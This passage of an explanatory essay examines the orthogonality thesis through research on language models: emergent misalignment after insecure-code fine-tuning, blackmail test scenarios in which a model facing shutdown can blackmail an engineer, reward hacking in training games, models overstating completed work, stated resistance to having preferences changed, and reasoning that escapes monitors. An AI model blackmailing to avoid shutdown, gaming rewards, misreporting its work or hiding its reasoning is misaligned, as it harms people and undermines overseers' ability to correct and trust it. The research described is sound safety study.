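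The exception matters because today's models are trained on text about it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Marks and colleagues asked the model how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, including a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep this quiet. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given it such a goal, and think it more likely that the model picked a familiar character from stories about AI. This fits Heylighen's view that models absorb what people write, but people also write about villains, so a model that learns what is plausible also learns how villains behave.

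### What it costs to be ready for any goal

Engineers face a practical version of the question when they decide how closely to tie a system's skills to its task. The online essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished AI could switch to any other goal while running. It argues that runtime orthogonality greatly reduces performance.

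An AI that could switch goals easily would have three separate parts. A world model predicts the result of each action, a reward function scores those results, and a planner picks the action with the best score. The maximiser in the factory by the river works like this. If engineers replaced its count of paperclips with a measure of the townspeople's health, the rest of the machine would work as before.

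Planning everything from scratch takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, a planner that checks every sequence has to compare 100,000 of them before it acts. Many systems instead learn from experience which action usually works in a given situation and then take it, much as a bus driver follows a familiar route without looking at a map. This is faster, but it builds the goal into the system's habits, which may be useless if the goal changes. Some systems also learn only the facts that affected their reward, so they may lack the knowledge they would need to pursue a different goal.

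This argument is a good reason to expect goals and skills to be mixed together in many trained systems. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip maximiser, which never needs to switch to another final goal and so could have the more efficient design, with paperclip-making built into all its habits.

The argument is stronger against the idea that such a machine could take over a town. To do that, the machine would have to understand weapons, law and how frightened people behave, and a system trained only to run a paperclip factory would have little reason to learn these things. If it did have such broad knowledge and could use it to plan in new situations, it would already have most of what it needs to be flexible, and the same knowledge would serve another goal almost as well. The essay's argument is therefore least reassuring about general planners, the machines people worry about most.

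Training can also favour some goals over others. If a long game gives a reward only at the end, a system that begins by acting at random may never reach the reward. Developers can help by also rewarding the system for exploring and collecting materials. The system may then come to want exploration and materials for their own sake, because training rewarded them.

### Whether a narrow goal would survive competition

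*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, applies a similar idea to superintelligent minds. Its author accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality and that strange minds are possible, and denies only that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to a "semantically thin" final goal, such as making paperclips, that it happened to pick up in training.

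A goal like maximising paperclips takes work to maintain. People can count paperclips easily, but a machine that thinks in terms of atoms has to decide how far a wire can bend before it stops being a paperclip, and it might have to decide again whenever its understanding of physics improved. It would also have to go on caring about paperclips after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that simply wanted to become more capable would have none of this work. The essay predicts that such rivals will win, because intelligence helps in every environment, while a trait like claws helps in only one kind. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that survival, resources and intelligence start out as means but become ends under competition.

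The essay offers human history as evidence. An urge to explore the next valley grew into a desire to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status helped produce rockets and abstract mathematics. The author asks why, if intelligence changed our goals so much, it would leave a superintelligence with its original goal. But people, unlike a machine with a single goal, had other motives to draw on when they reflected.

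How much the maintenance matters depends on how much it slows growth and how long the competition lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking after its goal slows a maximiser's growth from 10 to 9.9 per cent a year. A rival that started at the same size and grew at the full 10 per cent would be only about 1 per cent larger after ten years, but two and a half times as large after a thousand. If the maximiser started at twice the rival's size, the rival would need about 760 years to catch up, and the fate of the people living near them would be settled long before then.

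A mind that loved thinking for its own sake might also be at a disadvantage in a race with a paperclip maximiser. It might spend some of its computing power on beautiful theorems that did not help it win, while the maximiser would study physics only as far as that was useful for winning and could put off making paperclips until later. The essay grants that a maximiser can do science "for now", but doubts that its motives would survive repeated changes in how it understands the world.

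Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. One reader noted that ants are very successful, and suggested that large numbers of simple AIs might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones by copying themselves quickly and stealing useful tricks from one another. The author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the world, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

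A machine with a narrow goal might also need to win only once, because if it became strong enough to stop every rival, no competitor would be left to replace it. The author calls this the real crux and replies that ruling would still be very hard, because the machine would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. This reply explains why the machine would still need intelligence, but not why it would come to want intelligence more than paperclips.

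The author says the argument would be weakened by evidence such as a series of increasingly capable models that kept exactly their training targets while their concepts changed greatly, or a complex environment in which agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals. Until something like that happens, the author bets on the minds that seek intelligence.

Some readers replied that the essay attacks a claim nobody holds. One said the orthogonality thesis is about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch in a universe without competitors. That reader thought it obviously false that competition would produce every goal equally often, and noted that the forum had long discussed what happens to a goal when a mind's concepts change. The author insisted that the strong form of the thesis does say that goals and intelligence are independent.

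The readers are right about the formal thesis, but the popular story does describe a machine that rewrites itself, conquers the world and still wants only paperclips. The essay fairly challenges anyone who treats that story as a forecast, but its author can also confuse "possible" with "likely". Another reader noticed that the essay sets out to deny that we should *expect* such a mind, whereas the author said in a note that the target was the view that such a mind *can* exist.

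### Whether simple goals are easier to build

In 2012, Bostrom wrote that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals", such as making paperclips, than one with humanlike values. If programmers have to write the goal down, he is surely right. They can define the digits of pi in a few lines of code, but nobody can do the same even for the values we use when shopping. A buyer cares about price, safety, looks and reliability but can't say exactly how much each matters, and is also influenced by preferences they have never noticed.

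Developers don't write down a language model's values. As Marks and colleagues explain, the model first learns to predict how all sorts of documents continue. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Developers then train it to produce the replies of a helpful character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly selects and refines one of the humanlike characters the model has already learned to portray.

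Bostrom's order of difficulty then seems to be reversed, at least for behaviour. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, Anthropic says that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default, and that "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". For example, Claude once promised to bring Anthropic's employees their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

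Human writing might shape a model's motives as well as its behaviour. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so their motives are more likely to form around those concepts. Carlsmith had seen models deceive people and resist being switched off, but mostly for reasons that humans could recognise, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model doing so to pursue an alien goal.

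None of this proves that a language model has humanlike final goals. Anthropic is unsure whether the later training also gives a model goals of its own, apart from those of the character it plays. It also warns that longer and more intensive training of this kind could make AIs less humanlike. The scale of this training grew substantially in 2025. If developers rely more on scores that a computer can check, simple targets may again become the easiest to train for, though a system that learns to score well on a target may still have a different goal.

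Bostrom foresaw that a machine built as a detailed copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives without anyone specifying them, unless the copying corrupted them. It is harder to say how much a language model inherits, because it learns from what people wrote and not from their brains.

### Why complicated goals may be no safer

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to build a machine with a simple goal. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they write that gradient descent, the standard training method, makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences disproportionately easy to instil. This makes the literal paperclip maximiser a poor forecast, but they don't think it gives people more reason to feel safe.

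*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* accepts that learning from human writing improves the odds, but not by enough. It compares this to asking monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typos, which is vastly easier than asking for all of Shakespeare but will still fail. Even an AI that picked up something like love or kindness might care about it in slightly the wrong way. *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?* argues that raising an AI like a child would not solve this, because its different design and origin would lead it to respond differently from a child.

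They also doubt that a system becomes like the people it predicts. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and her predictions would get worse if it did. A model that learned to imitate only kind people might likewise give a moving performance of kindness without being kind.

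The analogy shows that imitation need not create the feelings it portrays, but a convincing imitation of a harmless person might be harmless anyway. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the main arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Their conclusion applies to AIs that learn only to imitate, but today's assistants are also rewarded in training for solving problems and pleasing users.

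Carlsmith gives a different reason for hope. An AI with strange motives might still reliably refuse to seize power, just as a program can reliably recognise cats in photographs without seeing them as we do. He thinks this goal leaves more room for error than building an AI that we could trust to remake the world, because even a small error in that AI's values might ruin the result. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on the strange motives of machines more intelligent than we are.

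Having many goals doesn't protect people by itself. Heylighen argues that competing values keep one another in check, as a dieter's wish to lose weight limits how much they eat. That works when one value opposes the harm. Suppose a machine has 200 strange preferences and divides the land around the river among them, giving some to spirals, some to a particular shade of blue, and some to elegant computer code. It would be less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser, but the townspeople would still lose their land unless at least one of its preferences was to leave them a place.

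### What would follow for people

If Heylighen is right about language models, an assistant asked to run a paperclip factory poses little danger to people. He worries more about people who use AI to do harm, and about AIs that copy themselves. If AIs had to compete to survive and reproduce, they could evolve values of their own and start taking electricity that people need, so he advises against giving them the ability to replicate. Such AIs would have values from the start, as living things do, but his argument does not imply that these would include a liking for human company.

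If flexibility reduces an AI's performance as much as *Orthogonality is expensive* argues, there might be many specialised AIs that know too little outside their own work to threaten anyone. There might also be a few very general ones, depending on how much performance is lost with each gain in flexibility. A reader of the essay suggested that the effect on safety could change over time. It should be easy to give a chatbot friendly habits and hard to make it seek power, while the reverse might be true of an AI trained to win long games.

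If AIs take their characters from human writing, we would at least recognise their motives. Such an AI might enjoy an engineer's company much as a person would. It might also take after someone cruel or ambitious, and developers could bring out such a character by accident, for example by rewarding a model for cheating at programming.

The argument from competition offers people the least reassurance. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says that "no love for humans follows", and its author told a reader that the essay does not argue that people and these AIs are likely to coexist peacefully. The author finds some consolation in the thought that a universe without us might still contain understanding and beauty. That would not help the town by the river, because a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would still need water to cool its computers, even if it had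 no use for paperclips.

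## What experiments on language models show

Most of the arguments so far concern machines that nobody has built, but researchers can experiment on existing language models by retraining them, questioning them and putting them in invented dilemmas. They can test whether a model's values can change while its abilities stay much the same, compare the goals of more and less capable models, and look for concern for people that doesn't depend on their usefulness. Researchers measure values by what a model says and chooses, because nobody has a reliable way to read a final goal from its internal settings.

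### Worse conduct, similar ability

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

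Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative comparison, because it teaches much the same skill as insecure code without that framing. The apparent purpose of the code seems to have changed the model's conduct elsewhere.

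The size of the original effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the models gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards as interesting, but 6 per cent of the time to 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, which anyone can download, and collected more than a million answers. Each model had to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described hunting the person down with a gun.

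GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 3 points worse than the secure version in one run and 4 in the other.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding skill before their other conduct became measurably worse. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. When they trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. This happened much earlier in training, so stopping in time meant losing more of the skill. Reckless medical advice already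 harms people, so it is harder for a model to learn to give it without becoming more harmful in general.

A model that gives terrible answers may simply have become less competent. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured ability separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then used 3,202 test questions to look for eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the same subject as the training. Two other language models graded the answers. For each kind of conduct, the change is

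Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the share afterwards. If a model deceives people in 20 per cent of its answers before and 60 per cent afterwards, the change is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that every answer is now bad.

The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. Ability is the average result on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The last column shows the change in how often the model's answers made sense.

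| Model | Worsening of conduct (Δ) | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

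Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability scores, and four of those six behaved considerably worse. But those four also gave coherent answers less often, by 11 to 27 points, so the fine-tuning changed more than their values. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case because its ability and coherence hardly changed. Most of its conduct hardly changed either, but its deception score rose by 0.425. A rise of that size would take a model from deceiving people in half of its answers to deceiving them in about 71 per cent.

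Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. The fine-tuning method reached only part of the model's unusual design, so this may not mean that the model's values were especially firm.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models changed more. The two results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's trend depended on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table has 70 billion.

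### Values that move together

These results support the orthogonality thesis in one respect, because the models lost much of their good conduct but kept nearly all of their skill at mathematics. That could not happen if good conduct came automatically with the skill. The results also give some support to the view that goals and intelligence develop together, because the models did not learn the new task in isolation. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led to other bad behaviour, such as recommending violence, so a developer who wanted a model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise kind would have had to take extra care to get one.

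One explanation is that the model has already learned many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a villainous one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the connections involved exist before fine-tuning. They recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions.

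Fine-tuning doesn't change every kind of bad conduct by the same amount, so two models that look equally bad on a short test can be bad in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad conduct, most often deception.

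*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how deep any of these changes go. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the answers in the training data differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. If something as superficial as length can affect the results so much, some of what researchers count as changes in a model's values may only be changes in its style.

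### Training better conduct

Training can also improve a model's conduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

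Harder tests examine how a model behaves when doing wrong would serve its goal. In one fictional scenario from Anthropic, a model has the goal of serving American interests and reads a company's emails. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or let him go ahead. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

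Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of this kind lowered it to about 1 per cent.

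Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from much less material that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

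This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, since learning to give good advice improved the model's own behaviour when it faced temptation. But training directly on dilemmas like the test improved the model's score on the test without improving its results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct belonged to a character it was playing.

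Earlier training affects what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. A set of examples can illustrate several principles, and the documents seem to influence which one the model learns.

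It is less clear how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of similar documents survived further training by reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, the model behaved much the same whether it had been trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones.

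Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with the success of the advice conversations, this suggests that developers can change a model's values without much loss of ability, but cannot yet predict how far a given change will spread to other contexts.

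### Whether more capable models have more consistent goals

A model might give sensible answers to separate questions without having an overall ranking of outcomes. To look for such a ranking, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which outcome it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues asked questions with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

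They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the answers. A model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, so each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the score fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average score of 1, a pet goldfish has an average score of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

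Such scores predicted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. The more capable models' scores for gambles were also closer to the average score of the possible results, weighted by probability, as the paperclip maximiser's decision rule requires.

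Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some things as means to other things, using 20 short scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If one starting point gives a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other gives 20 per cent, a model that scores the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0 should score the starting points at 7 and 2. More capable models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern vanished when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The models were therefore taking some account of how likely each starting point was to lead to each ending.

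The rankings also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the rankings still failed to predict many choices.

### How the models weighed lives

The same method can estimate how many of one thing a model would exchange for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted the answers to a curve,

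U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the country. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, the model treats one life in the first country as worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain people.

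This curve flattens out, unlike the maximiser's linear utility function. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. A model that really valued outcomes this way would have less and less reason to pursue more of the same thing.

The exchange rates are weaker evidence than they look. The model only picked one of two letters, each standing for a hypothetical outcome, and it had no way to refuse or to answer that the lives mattered equally. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. The denial could be insincere, but the model might also take a direct question about equality more seriously than one of thousands of odd comparisons.

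The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. It describes each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. News that ten people survived a disaster implies that there was a disaster, so a model's answer might reflect what it infers about the situation as well as how it values the lives. Averaging over both orders of the options removes a simple preference for the first one, but not this ambiguity.

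The consistency is harder to dismiss, because random answers would produce more circular preferences. But a model could also give consistent answers by reliably reproducing attitudes from its training data. To find out whether a ranking reflects a goal, researchers have to observe what the model does to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Whether the goals also improve

A model's goals can become more consistent without becoming better. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and did not change with capability. But more capable models were also more strongly opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This resembles goal preservation, although it was only a stated preference and the models did nothing to resist a change.

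More capable models from different developers also ranked outcomes more alike. Mazeika and colleagues think this is more likely to come from training on much of the same text than from intelligence bringing moral knowledge. GPT-4o's weighting of lives by country also counts against the moral-knowledge explanation, unless the exchange rates are an artefact of the questions.

Training a model for ability can also teach it unwanted habits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games in which a model could score well by exploiting a hidden flaw, such as a poor measure of success or a chance to evaluate its own work. After reinforcement learning, models often exploited the flaws although nobody had told them to. This fits Hutter's warning that a reward maximiser might interfere with whatever produces its reward. It does not show that the models sought survival or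 resources, a result that would be closer to instrumental convergence.

The people who write a reward function can also introduce flaws into it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

People who work closely with these models disagree about how good the models' values are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. evhub would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want, but considers it a close call. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models play down problems in their own work and sometimes write reports that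 convince reviewers the models have done something they haven't. The two judgements are partly about different things, since a model can have admirable views on ethics and still exaggerate how much of a job it has finished.

### Concern that costs something

A model that talks kindly to its users may only have learned that users like kindness. To find out whether it cares about someone, researchers would need to see whether it still helps that person when doing so sets back its own goal and brings it no benefit. For example, they could give a model a target number of paperclips to make and let it give up some of them to help an engineer. If it gave up 20 while the engineer could still repair its machines, but none after the engineer retired, its help was probably a means to more paperclips. If it still gave up 20 after the retirement, that would be some evidence of concern, though the model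 might only be following a habit from training.

GPT-4o's high scores for the well-being of other AIs don't pass this test, because the model gave up nothing and the other AIs did not have to stop being useful. Some models also gave moderately high scores to outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. A model's preference for other AIs might therefore include a preference for more systems like itself, which is different from caring about a companion.

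The blackmail tests come closer, because Kyle is no use to the model and is about to wipe it, so it cannot be treating him well in return for help. A model that doesn't blackmail him also gives up the chance to keep pursuing the goal in its instructions. After training on the advice conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 usually still didn't blackmail him.

The model's refusal to blackmail Kyle is little evidence that it values companionship. In one example, its explanation noted that blackmail could destroy Kyle's marriage and would violate his privacy, but it let the wipe go ahead mainly because the company's leaders had approved it and because an AI should accept legitimate oversight. A person can refuse to blackmail a stranger on principle without wanting the stranger's company, and a reliable principle would be enough to keep Kyle safe.

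The model may also have given up little by its own standards when it refused, because its goal of serving American interests may have been weaker than its goal of behaving well. The instructions set out the first goal in a few lines, whereas the model had been trained at length to behave well.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model would keep caring about a particular companion, human or AI, who was no longer useful. A convincing test would also have to give the model time to form a relationship and conceal that the researchers were looking for loyalty.

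### How little this says about a single-minded agent

A paperclip maximiser keeps its one final goal, but current models may not hold even an assigned goal for long. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, aims to measure how far agents move away from their original objective when they work alone for extended periods. Such drift is some evidence of how well a model follows instructions, but very little evidence of how an agent with only one goal would behave.

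In all the experiments on changing values, people, not the model, chose the training. The experiments therefore don't test whether a powerful agent would revise its own final goal after thinking about it, as Adelstein expects, or would protect that goal, as Bostrom expects. The ease of retraining a language model also doesn't show that people could retrain a machine able to stop them. All these models learned from human writing. Experiments on them can show that values and ability vary independently to some extent in systems of this kind, but the models are a small and unusual sample of the minds the orthogonality thesis covers.

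Good behaviour in a test is also easier to interpret in a system that could gain little by behaving badly later. While still weak, a maximiser would not blackmail Kyle if it expected the company to find out and shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues say that current models are not yet capable enough for faults like blackmail to be catastrophic, and that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

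Reading a model's written reasoning helps show whether it acts on principle or from calculation, but only if the model writes down the reasons that determine its actions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.
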